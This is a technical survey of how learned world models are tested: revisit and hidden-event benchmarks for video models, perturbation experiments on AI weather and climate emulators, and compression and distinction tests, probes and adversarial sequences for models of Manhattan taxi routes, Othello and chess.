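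Wu and colleagues built LoopBench to measure the gain. The model leaves a place, passes through one or more others and returns, or it turns the camera away and back. A program then compares the final view with the model's own earlier view, using features from an image network. A score of 1 means the features are identical. Averaged over 12 kinds of path, Matrix-Game 2.0 scored 0.587 with its ordinary sliding window and 0.778 with WorldTrace, a gain of 32.6%. On the longest trips, WorldTrace raised the score from 0.251 to 0.698. Averaged views alone scored 0.576, so the benefit came from keeping particular frames intact. After a 360-degree turn, WorldTrace raised the score only from 0.406 to 0.423.

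A model can do better with a selected part of its history than with all of it. In *WorldMemBench*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested one model with its complete history, with only recent frames, and with recent frames plus older ones that showed the part of the scene now in view. The last option beat recent frames alone on all eleven measures and the complete history on eight.

### Returning to an unchanged scene

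MIND compares a model's predictions with recorded footage instead of with the frames the model generated on its first visit to a place. Volunteers steered a character or camera through scenes in a game engine, producing 250 videos with every action recorded. A model receives the start of a video, averaging more than 45 seconds, and the actions for the rest, and has to predict more than two minutes of frames.

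Ye and colleagues report that context memory improves their model by more than 4%. Their figures support this only for first-person videos, where the pixel error falls by about 5%, from 0.1091 to 0.1035. For third-person videos it falls by about 2%, from 0.1066 to 0.1042. The model with memory also followed camera commands less accurately. In a separate test on paths that go out and return, Matrix-Game 2.0 was told to move left and then right, but it stood still and then ended far to the right of its starting point. A position error like this makes a model's memory seem poor even if it is perfect.

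A model that reproduces a scene correctly the first time the camera returns to it may still get it wrong on later returns. Zhou and colleagues turned the camera away and back three times and compared each return with the original view. Across nine models, the score for objects' appearance, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.229 between the first return and the third. Part of this drop came from growing errors in the camera angle, but scores for scenery also fell in rollouts where the camera left and returned correctly.

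A high similarity score can also mean that little changes in the video. *R2M-Bench* (2026) tries to correct for this with a relative score that separates how well the model recovers a revisited view from how stable the video is overall.

### Events that should continue off-screen

On all of these revisit scores, a model can pass for an unchanged scene by storing the old picture and showing it again, without predicting what happened in between. If the camera turns away from a burning match and then back, the old picture would be wrong because the match should be shorter.

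*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 360 real and computer-rendered clips in which an object moves or changes, leaves the view and returns. Its reappearance score combines how often a detector finds the object after its return with the detector's confidence. None of the ten models tested reached 0.6. Matrix-Game 2.0 had the best visual quality but the lowest reappearance score, 0.157. LTX-Video scored 0.330, partly because it hardly moved the camera, so the object never left the view. The score also counts an object as found if it comes back recognisable but unchanged, even when it should have changed, so *MemoBench* adds yes/no questions about the object's state and path. Among the models that moved the camera, the best passed 55.6% of the questions about memory.

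Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, asked more specifically whether models continue events that are hidden from view. In each of their 225 tasks, an event begins, such as water running into a glass, and is then hidden by an obstacle, darkness or a turn of the camera. To succeed, a model has to continue the event, obey physics and keep the rest of the scene intact. Every model succeeded less than 10% of the time in the main results. For Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro together, the event progressed in 84.6% of cases in full view but in only 17.4% when hidden. HY-WorldPlay, a model built for consistent revisits, never continued an event. Ma and colleagues conclude that memory-based designs strengthen a bias towards static scenes.

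*WorldMemBench* reports a similar pattern. HY-WorldPlay ranked first on all seven measures of static memory but scored only 0.294 on events. However, the test gives zero whenever an event never starts, and HY-WorldPlay started only 31.7% of them. Dividing 0.294 by 0.317 shows that it answered about 93% of the questions correctly for the events it did start. Its low score therefore comes much more from failing to start events than from forgetting.

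The two tests give conflicting results for LingBot-World. It scored 0.808 on events in *WorldMemBench*, but Ma and colleagues found progress in only 3.4% of its hidden events. *WorldMemBench* also gives credit when the result of an event is still there when the camera returns, which is easier to achieve if the event ended before the camera left. Both tests use a VLM as judge. *World Observer* (2026) argues that a VLM can assess whether a reappearance looks natural but can't verify where an object went while it was out of view. Rendered scenes can avoid this problem because the software that moves the object records its true position.

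### What Google DeepMind says about Genie 4

Google DeepMind released Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. Its Genie 4 page lists the limit as "around a minute of continuous interaction". 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites The Verge as saying that scenes stay coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in the public version of Genie 3. The developer's figure is safer for planning.

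Google DeepMind says that reasoning from Gemini models helps keep a simulation coherent and continuous. It also warns that visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around a scene. Revisit tests create these conditions on purpose.

*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects visual inconsistencies that viewers spotted in the launch videos. A castle tower changes from square to round within about eleven seconds, and a motorcyclist gains a helmet. These are anecdotes from edited footage and don't establish a failure rate. Ma and colleagues ran a controlled test on the previous version, Genie 3. Hidden events progressed in 2.9% of cases, and none of its videos met all the criteria.

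## Perturbing learned models of weather and other chaotic systems

Testers of learned weather models have an advantage over testers of video models, because meteorologists already know a good deal about how the atmosphere should respond to a given change. A learned weather model takes the winds, temperature, humidity and pressure across the globe, predicts them some hours ahead, and repeats from its own prediction. Most such models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models beat the best physics-based models on common scores for up to ten days ahead and run at least 10,000 times faster.

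### How errors double in a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially on average, although the states themselves stay within bounds. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate of growth. If d₀ is a very small initial difference and d_t the difference after time t, then, for as long as the difference stays small,

d_t ≈ d₀ e^{λt}

and it doubles every (ln 2)/λ. The L in the error-growth bound was the largest stretch in any single step, whereas λ averages over the whole trajectory.

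A simple example is a dial whose position is a number from 0 up to 1. Every day the number doubles and drops its whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. Small differences double daily, so the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. Two dials that start at 0.300 and 0.301 stand at 0.600 and 0.632 after five days, and at 0.800 and 0.056 after eight. A forecaster who measures the starting position a thousand times more precisely can predict only about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

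In the atmosphere, too, errors as large as those in today's forecasts double in about a day, according to *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026).

### When only the statistics can be right

Past some point, then, no model can say where the dial will be on a given day. It can still be right about how often the dial is where. From almost every starting position, the dial spends a tenth of its days in each tenth of its range. This distribution, μ, is invariant: if many dials are spread out according to μ, they are still spread out that way a day later. The average of any quantity g along a typical trajectory approaches its average over μ:

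(1/T) Σ g(x_t) → ∫ g dμ

This lets us distinguish plausible from accurate exactly. A trajectory is accurate if the predicted state x̂_t stays close to the true state x_t, which no model can achieve past the predictability limit. To be plausible, it only needs the right long-run averages, and a model can achieve those for as long as it runs. For example, replaying a past year's weather as a forecast for next year would give realistic storms, in realistic numbers, on the wrong days. A distribution of forecasts can still be accurate past the predictability limit, because the correct distribution at long range is μ.

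Training on squared error makes forecasts less plausible here. If a quantity has variance σ², a randomly chosen typical state has an expected squared error of 2σ², while a forecast of the long-run mean has an expected squared error of only σ². Training therefore pushes forecasts towards the mean, even though an atmosphere at its mean everywhere has no storms and never occurs.

### Disturbances with a known outcome

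Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, disturbed a learned model called Pangu-Weather in four ways whose consequences are textbook meteorology. They first had to hold the background still. If N is the model and x̄ the average state for a season, the model would drift away from x̄ by N(x̄) − x̄ in one step. They subtracted that drift every time:

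x_{t+1} = N(x_t) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Without a disturbance, the state stays at x̄, so any change is a response to the disturbance. The term f is a steady push, used only in the first experiment.

- They warmed the tropical air around 120° east by 0.1 degrees a day. Winds near the heating formed the pattern that theory predicts, and a chain of highs and lows spread into both hemispheres over 20 days.
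- They put a trough, a dip in the pressure pattern, into the winter jet stream over the North Pacific. Storms with fronts developed downstream, along with the small "polar lows" that form there in real winters. In summer conditions the storms were much weaker.
- They created an area of low pressure halfway up the atmosphere but left out the wind that normally circles it. Air should first rush inwards, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it. The wind reached about 5 metres per second after one hour and 10 after three, and by six hours it blew almost along the pressure contours.
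- They placed weak lows in the tropical Atlantic. Lows shallower than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) failed to intensify, and deeper ones became hurricanes. When they removed all the moisture from a deep one, it died out.

The moist and dry lows in the last experiment are effectively a minimal pair, and the model got both right. Nothing in its training forces a local disturbance to spread at a physically possible speed, and Hakim and Masanam had expected an instant global response, but they didn't see one in any experiment. They compared the results with theory and earlier studies, without running the same experiments in a physics-based model, so the agreement is mostly qualitative. This comparison would not have caught a hurricane that grew somewhat too slowly.

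### Disturbances too small to see

Any small error on the dial doubles in a day. In the atmosphere, very small errors grow much faster because they grow inside thunderstorms, which can change completely within hours, and then spread to larger weather systems. Each improvement in the measurements therefore extends the forecast by less than the last, and the forecast horizon can't go beyond about two weeks. Selz and Craig call this the butterfly effect, and it is stronger than ordinary chaos.

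They had tried Pangu-Weather alone in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023) and found none of the fast early growth. In 2026 they tested six learned models. Each made five forecasts from almost the same state, with differences a thousandth the size of the uncertainty in today's starting conditions. The reference was ICON, a physics-based model, which they ran on a 2.5-kilometre grid that can simulate thunderstorms directly. They measured how far the five forecasts had separated by

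DKE = var(u) + var(v)

where u and v are the east–west and north–south winds. DKE stands for difference kinetic energy.

In ICON, the difference kinetic energy (DKE) grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather and the much larger Aurora, it grew at the usual slow rate from the start, or even shrank a little. After about two days, it grew at a similar rate in every model, learned or not.

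Other learned models did show faster early growth, GraphCast most of all. But when Selz and Craig moved FourCastNet and NeuralGCM from graphics chips to ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared, probably because rounding error on the graphics chips had been larger than the disturbance. The growth was also in the wrong places. ICON's forecasts diverged where it was raining, while these models produced noise spread fairly evenly over the map. GraphCast would have scored well on a test that measured only the growth rate.

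They also varied the size of the disturbance between 0.1% and 100% of today's uncertainty. ICON's forecast horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Pangu-Weather's kept lengthening by the same amount with each reduction, which would mean that the weather could be predicted indefinitely far ahead with good enough measurements. GraphCast's levelled off at about 15 days, which is reasonable, but it did so because of numerical noise.

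### Passing one test and failing the other

Pangu-Weather passed the first set of tests and failed the second. Hakim and Masanam's disturbances were large, most at least a thousand kilometres across, and the winds and waves that carry such disturbances appear in every day of the training data. The fast growth of tiny errors depends on thunderstorms, which ERA5 represents only roughly because the model behind it has a grid of about 31 kilometres. ERA5's own errors are also about a thousand times larger than the disturbances in the second test, so it contains no examples from which a model could learn the effects of such small differences.

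Training models to minimise squared error adds to the problem because it pushes their forecasts towards the average outcome. If a storm is equally likely over either of two towns, the model forecasts a half-strength storm over both. Small features become unpredictable first, so they fade from the forecast first. FourCastNet's forecasts had too little wind energy even in features 2,000 kilometres across.

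Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that this smoothing isn't the main reason for the missing butterfly effect. They used the two-scale Lorenz 96 equations, in which 8 slow variables represent large weather systems and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. They trained 12 versions of one network, all on squared error, and varied only the training data. Some versions were trained on every variable at every time step of the equations, and others on only the slow variables or only every fifth or tenth step.

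The networks trained on complete data reproduced the fast growth of tiny errors, even though they were trained on squared error. Those trained on the coarsest data did not, and their Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was about eight times too small. Yet their forecasts of those variables were about seven times better. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that a model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small scales without the errors that grow there. If they are right, learned weather models forecast well partly because they don't reproduce the fast growth of tiny errors.

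Pangu-Weather fits this account. It consists of four separately trained networks with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The 24-hour network gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network had something like a butterfly effect, and its forecasts were skilful for 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the one on Lorenz 96, because the 1-hour network takes 24 steps to cover each day and so has more chances to add its own errors. The 1-hour network also produced small-scale variation that hardly exists in ERA5, which is one reason Hassanzadeh and colleagues call its behaviour only "butterfly-like".

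They also trained networks to predict the past. A physics-based simulation run backwards soon becomes unstable, because reversed friction amplifies every small error. Their backward network for ERA5 stayed skilful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward one. The atmosphere it had learned was smoother and more reversible than the real one.

The missing butterfly effect matters little for tomorrow's forecast, because errors in today's starting conditions are so large that they skip the fast stage of growth. Selz and Craig see no sign that it harms such forecasts, except possibly in rare situations such as heavy storms over North America. It is very important, though, for anyone who uses a learned model to find out how predictable the weather is.

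### What probabilistic models changed

Newer models produce many different forecasts from one starting state. Several learn from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for an observed value y is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent forecasts from the model, and lower is better. The first term favours forecasts close to what happened, and the second favours forecasts that differ from one another. The model can now put the storm over one town in half of its forecasts and over the other in the rest, and has no reason to blur it.

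Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues compared four of these models, using 50 five-day forecasts from each, with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Blurring had largely disappeared, and GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS had realistic amounts of wind energy at every scale. But in the physics-based ensemble, energy moves from small features to larger ones as the forecast goes on, and these three models didn't reproduce that. In GenCast and AIFS-ENS, energy built up in the small features instead. NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a conventional fluid solver with learned components, moved energy in the right direction but had too little of it at small scales.

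The study also reports that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, but it is a weak test of this. It uses a single starting date, and at a scale of about 400 kilometres three of the models began with their forecasts already as far apart as they could get. Only NeuralGCM-ENS began with a small spread, which did not grow as it should have. Selz and Craig tested GenCast more directly by fixing its random numbers, so that the tiny disturbance was the only difference between forecasts. GenCast showed slightly faster early growth, which again came from noise.

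### Long-run statistics

A climate model needs to get the long-run statistics right, but it doesn't need to get any particular day right. Low one-step error doesn't guarantee the right statistics. Suppose two models of the dial are never wrong by more than 0.001 in one step. The first adds a small random error each day. Its long-run distribution is exactly right, because adding random errors to evenly spread positions leaves them evenly spread. The second rounds each prediction down to ten binary digits. Doubling a binary number shifts its digits one place to the left, so the predicted position loses one digit a day, reaches 0 by the eleventh day and stays there.

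After its first step, the second model makes no errors, because a real dial at 0 would also stay at 0. But the model always reaches 0, which a real dial almost never does, and a test of single steps can't detect this.

Climate emulators, learned models that simulate years or decades of weather, face the same difficulty. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that most of those that step through time are trained on errors over a few days, although their users care about statistics over many years. Training on the long-run statistics would take a lot of compute, because they only emerge from a very large number of simulated states. Designers therefore use other safeguards. ACE2, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, has components that conserve the mass of the air and its water. Another emulator, cBottle, avoids rollouts by generating each state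 directly from the sea temperatures, so errors don't accumulate from one state to the next.

These methods work fairly well for the recent past. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight emulators on the years 1979 to 2024. The emulators simulated the climate of the period about as well as a conventional model, though some underestimated the warming trend. But they received the real sea temperatures throughout, which keep a simulated atmosphere close to the true climate. Stability can also depend on the hardware. Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, found that one version of NeuralGCM drifted and eventually became unstable on three types of Nvidia chip, so they ran it on Google's chips instead.

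### Storms stronger than any in the training data

The strongest storms are so rare that a model may have to forecast one stronger than any in its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created this situation by training FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 after removing every sample with a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above. These samples made up a quarter of the data. For a control version, they instead removed the same number of samples at random from those without such storms. They trained each version five times from different random weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

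The control model predicted the storms about as well as a model trained on all the data, although both made them somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, the storms deepened until their central pressure neared 988 hPa, the lowest tropical value in its training data, and then almost stopped deepening. The study defines Category 5 as a central pressure below 970 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already below 988 hPa, the model weakened it.

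On ordinary weather, all three versions scored about the same. Nothing in the usual scores would have warned a forecaster.

The training data did include equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics. These didn't help, probably because such storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released by condensing moisture. Strong cyclones from another ocean did help. When only those in the western Pacific were removed, the model forecast 3 of the 13 test storms there about as well as the version trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues studied only one fairly old model, and they expect, but haven't shown, that the result holds for others.

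The more recent *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) assessed GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models among them outperformed the European physics-based ensemble, by a larger margin near cyclones than globally. This is encouraging for cyclones in general, but testing whether these models can forecast storms stronger than any in their training data would require repeating the removal experiment on them.

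### Warmer seas

In a standard perturbation test, climate researchers raise the sea surface temperature by the same amount everywhere and see how the simulated atmosphere settles. Zhang and Merlis ran this test on ACE2, cBottle and NeuralGCM with 2 degrees of warming, and used the physics-based model AM4 for comparison.

Rainfall increased in all three models by roughly the expected 3% per degree. In ACE2 and NeuralGCM, wet regions became wetter and dry ones drier, as in AM4 (cBottle lacks the output needed to check). Zhang and Merlis suggest that the models could learn this from today's weather, since warm air already holds more moisture than cold air and moist air brings more rain.

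When the whole ocean is warmed uniformly, land should warm more than the sea. It did in NeuralGCM, but in cBottle it warmed too little, and in ACE2 some land areas cooled. In cBottle, the warming also increased the sunlight the planet absorbed by more than it increased the heat the planet lost, which in reality would mean runaway warming. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of sea, as El Niño does, cBottle gave a stable response, probably because the training data contain many warm patches but no uniformly warmer ocean.

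Perturbations can also separate the effects of causes that changed together in the historical record. In *ACE2* (2024), Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues report that the emulator accurately reproduces 80 years of global temperature trends, but that its responses to sea temperature and carbon dioxide are "not entirely realistic" when the two change separately. Both rose together over those decades, so the data provide little evidence of what each does alone. Henn and colleagues excluded carbon dioxide as an input in their comparison because a model can use its steady rise to infer the date and memorise when the big El Niños happened. According to Eos' *A Step Toward AI Modeling of the Whole Earth System*, when carbon dioxide was suddenly quadrupled in a later version of ACE2 with a simple ocean, the atmosphere reached its final climate almost immediately, when it should have taken as long as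 the ocean took to warm.

Training on more varied data helps. ACE2 does warm the land more than the sea when it learns from physics-based simulations of several climates. Henn and colleagues also ran their emulators with seas 2 and 4 degrees warmer, and the predictions diverged. They note that nobody has a definitive right answer for this experiment. Some features, such as the extra warming over land, appear in physics-based models generally and have a well-understood cause, so an emulator without them is almost certainly wrong. But physics-based models disagree about how clouds respond, so a mismatch with AM4 alone is weak evidence that an emulator's clouds are wrong.

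### What other fields can borrow

Several of these designs would also work on a model of a robot or a street. A tester can cancel the model's own drift before adding a disturbance, and can vary the disturbance over several orders of magnitude instead of choosing one size. A tester can also remove a class of events from the training data and, as a control, remove the same amount of data at random. This takes a lot of compute but gives an unusually clear answer. The butterfly tests are a good reason to check where a response appears as well as how large it is.

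A reference for comparison is harder to find in driving or robotics than in weather. Selz and Craig could run ICON because physicists know the equations of moving air, but there is no comparable simulator for a crowded junction or a crumpled shirt. Meteorologists also have more than 40 years of global records of the atmosphere's state, including winds and pressures, on a regular grid. A robot's camera shows only part of the state, and its logs may cover a few weeks. The logs also contain actions that people chose in response to what they saw, whereas nobody chooses where weather disturbances start.

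## Testing whether a sequence model tracks the state of street maps and board games

Street maps and board games have complete and exact rules, which makes them useful for testing sequence models. These models learn from lists of moves to predict the next move, much as a language model predicts the next word. The lists never show the map or the board. To predict a taxi's legal turns after "north, north, east" every time, a model has to keep track of where the taxi is, so it may learn a world model without ever receiving a state.

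Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed a test for worlds with finitely many states. Such a world, formally called a deterministic finite automaton, has a list of states and a rule that maps each state and move to either one next state or "illegal". For a taxi ride, the state is the current intersection plus the destination, and a move is a turn in one of eight compass directions.

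### Why legal next moves prove little

A model with no information about the state can come very close to perfect on the obvious test, which checks whether its next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a perfect model, one that accepts exactly the legal moves after every possible history, also gets every longer continuation right.

Their example is a variant of Connect-4. Players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column has no room. Now take a model that gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the players have done. A column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of boards without a full column is

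(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

On all of these boards, any move the model names is legal.

Two boards may allow the same next moves but differ in which moves become legal later. Vafa and colleagues describe one such pair, for which a tester needs at least four moves to find a difference. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves reveal no difference between the two boards.

### Compression and distinction

A continuation is a sequence of further moves, and it separates two states if it is legal from one and illegal from the other. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about automata, guarantees that every pair of different states has a continuation that separates them, once duplicate states are merged.

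Write q(s) for the state that a history s leads to, L_W(q) for the continuations that are legal from state q, and L_m(s) for the continuations that the model accepts after s. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold ε, which Vafa and colleagues usually set at 0.01. Compression requires that

if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then L_m(s₁) = L_m(s₂)

Distinction applies when the sequences s₁ and s₂ lead to different states, q(s₁) ≠ q(s₂). If a continuation is legal from the first state but not the second, the model must accept it after s₁ and reject it after s₂.

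Suppose the Connect-4 columns are only three disks high. The histories "1, 2" and "2, 1" lead to the same board, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. The histories "1, 1" and "1, 2" lead to different boards, although all seven columns are still open on both. Playing the first column twice more is legal after "1, 2", but after "1, 1" it would put a fourth disk in that column.

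To score distinction, let B_W be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and B_m the corresponding set for the model. With ∖ meaning "but not in",

recall = |B_W ∩ (L_m(s₁) ∖ L_m(s₂))| / |B_W|

precision = |B_m ∩ (L_W(q₁) ∖ L_W(q₂))| / |B_m|

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. A compression test has no real differences, so a pair of histories scores 1 if B_m, the set of the model's differences, is empty and 0 otherwise. Nobody can list every continuation, so Vafa and colleagues have the model generate 30 after the first history and check whether it accepts all of them after the second.

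The model that assigns each column a probability of 1/7 passes every compression test because it accepts every continuation after every history, but its distinction recall is 0. Compression and distinction correspond to the two halves of consistency under perturbation.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built three sets of training routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The first set contained the shortest path between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. For the second, they randomly lengthened the streets to imitate traffic, then found the shortest paths. The third contained random walks, which take any available street at each intersection. They trained a transformer from scratch on each set.

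They also trained a probe for each model, a small classifier that reads a fact, here the current intersection, from the network's internal activations.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
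| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models appear to have learned the map when judged by legal turns and the probe. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Yet when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, it usually accepted different continuations after each. The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed this test, called compression, for half the states. Its compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only single next turns.

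To see whether this matters in practice, they added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one and let the model continue. This perturbs the actions, and a model that tracks the taxi's position should still produce valid routes. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
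|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Detours caused two of the navigation models to fail, but the random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced, and 93% of the time when the replacement was always the legal turn it ranked lowest. MIT's news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world* incorrectly reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail.

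All three models are transformers trained to predict the next turn, so sequence prediction alone doesn't explain the failure. The random-walk model had the most data, with 4.7 billion tokens (turns and other symbols) against 120 million for the shortest-path model. But the traffic model was the same size as the random-walk model and went through its 1.7 billion tokens five times, so it processed more in total, and its performance still collapsed. The variety of the data apparently matters more than the amount. Shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so the data have no examples of how to continue after one, just as the recordings in the cup example never show the cup on the wrong side.

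Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The resulting map had streets at impossible angles and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate, and the map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

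### Tournament games and random games

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. Vafa and colleagues tested two transformers from an earlier study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022). One was trained on tournament games and the other on synthetic games of random legal moves. The tournament model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's own moves, the tournament model completed 5% of games legally and the synthetic model completed 97%. In MIT's article, Vafa attributes the difference to random players showing the full range of moves, including bad ones that champions would avoid.

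### Reading a representation and editing it

The probe scores for the taxi models were high even where compression was poor, so it is unclear what a probe can establish. *Emergent World Representations* used probes to read the contents of each Othello square from the network's activations. Linear probes did badly, but more flexible ones did well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes also work if they label discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

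A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the board. But the network may choose its moves without using that information, and a flexible probe may be computing the board from information about the moves stored in the activations.

Editing the activations can settle whether the network uses its board representation to choose moves. The researcher keeps the list of moves the same but changes the activations partway through the calculation to represent a different board, for example with one disc flipped. If the network uses the representation, it should now predict moves that are legal on the edited board, even though that board contradicts the game so far. The Othello network's predictions changed in this way. In the linear study, researchers could control the network's moves with simple vector arithmetic on the activations. According to *Automatically Finding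 Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later research describes a two-step procedure in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

Editing the network's internal representation of the board is an intervention, because it overrides the moves that usually determine that representation. A probe only observes, and what it reads could correlate with the network's choices without influencing them.

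In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) attached board probes to 24 chess models and tried to provoke illegal moves. For a model trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, only 19% of the illegal moves in one such attack would have been legal on the board that the probe read, so a misread board can't explain most of them. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has no causal role in most of their models. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because they probed only the last layer, where a network may already have finished using the board, and they didn't try the kind of edits that worked in Othello.

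### A good map and a poor sense of position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) edited the random-walk taxi model. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space that represents that intersection. They then "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its true position and adding the direction for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network's next turn led from the new position to the destination. This happened 8% of the time when they used the directions for random intersections, and never without the edit.

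The network also represents how streets connect. Probes trained on its activations during a ride could predict where a legal turn would lead in 89% of cases, at intersections left out of the probes' training. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the model has a highly faithful map, contrary to what the reconstructed map suggested.

The network makes illegal turns because it represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a small part of its activation space, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, a different intersection can become the most active one, and the network makes a turn that is legal there but illegal where the taxi is. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. These states make up 0.1% of all states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in test rides between randomly chosen points,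 where they account for 57% of the illegal turns.

A network can get a low compression score even when it recognises that two routes end at the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct intersection from the network after both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. In another experiment, they kept the two routes fixed and only moved the destination further away, and the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The network had recognised that both routes ended in the same place, but it often lost track of its position during the long continuation. Strengthening the correct position signal after each move raised the overall score from 0.52 to 0.69, so losing track of position explains a good part of the shortfall, but not all of it.

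The distinction matters little to someone who wants to use the model as a simulator, since a model that loses its place produces impossible routes however good its map is. It does matter for repairing the model, because the remedy is to train on long rides to distant places rather than on more streets. Beckmann and colleagues also found that the original diagnosis holds for the other two models. They could read the position reliably at only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17% in the traffic model, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model. The probes of Vafa and colleagues had scored above 90% on all three, so probe results depend heavily on how the probe is built and scored.

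### The probability threshold

A trained network gives every move some probability, so the compression and distinction scores depend on the threshold ε. These are the random-walk model's scores at four settings:

| ε | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Vafa and colleagues point out that no setting gives a perfect result on both, which is a fair reply to the charge that they picked a convenient threshold. But their description of their models as "very far from recovering the true street map" is hard to reconcile with 0.79 and 0.97.

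The compression test is also strict, because a pair fails if a single move in any of 30 continuations falls below the threshold. In the experiment with distant destinations, the longest continuations had around 85 moves, so 30 of them would contain about 2,550. If one move in 2,000 fell below the threshold at random, about 72% of pairs with that many moves would fail.

Treating improbable moves as illegal creates a further problem. A model trained on shortest paths should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, because no route in its data takes one. This may explain some of the model's low distinction recall. The detour test is better evidence because it depends only on whether the turns the model chooses are legal, and the shortest-path model's performance collapsed on that test.

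Balogh and Jelasity use no threshold. They call a model sound if its highest-probability move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, and they search for counterexamples. Their adversary plays White and always chooses the legal move that maximizes the probability the model gives to a single illegal reply. In ordinary tests, the models trained on the largest sets of games produced legal moves at least 99.75% of the time, but against one of them, trained on 10 million random games, the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games. An adversary that instead played the move the model ranked lowest, as in Vafa and colleagues' harder detours, succeeded in only 52% of games, less often than one that moved at random (67%). A model that does well on detours may therefore still fail against a stronger adversary.

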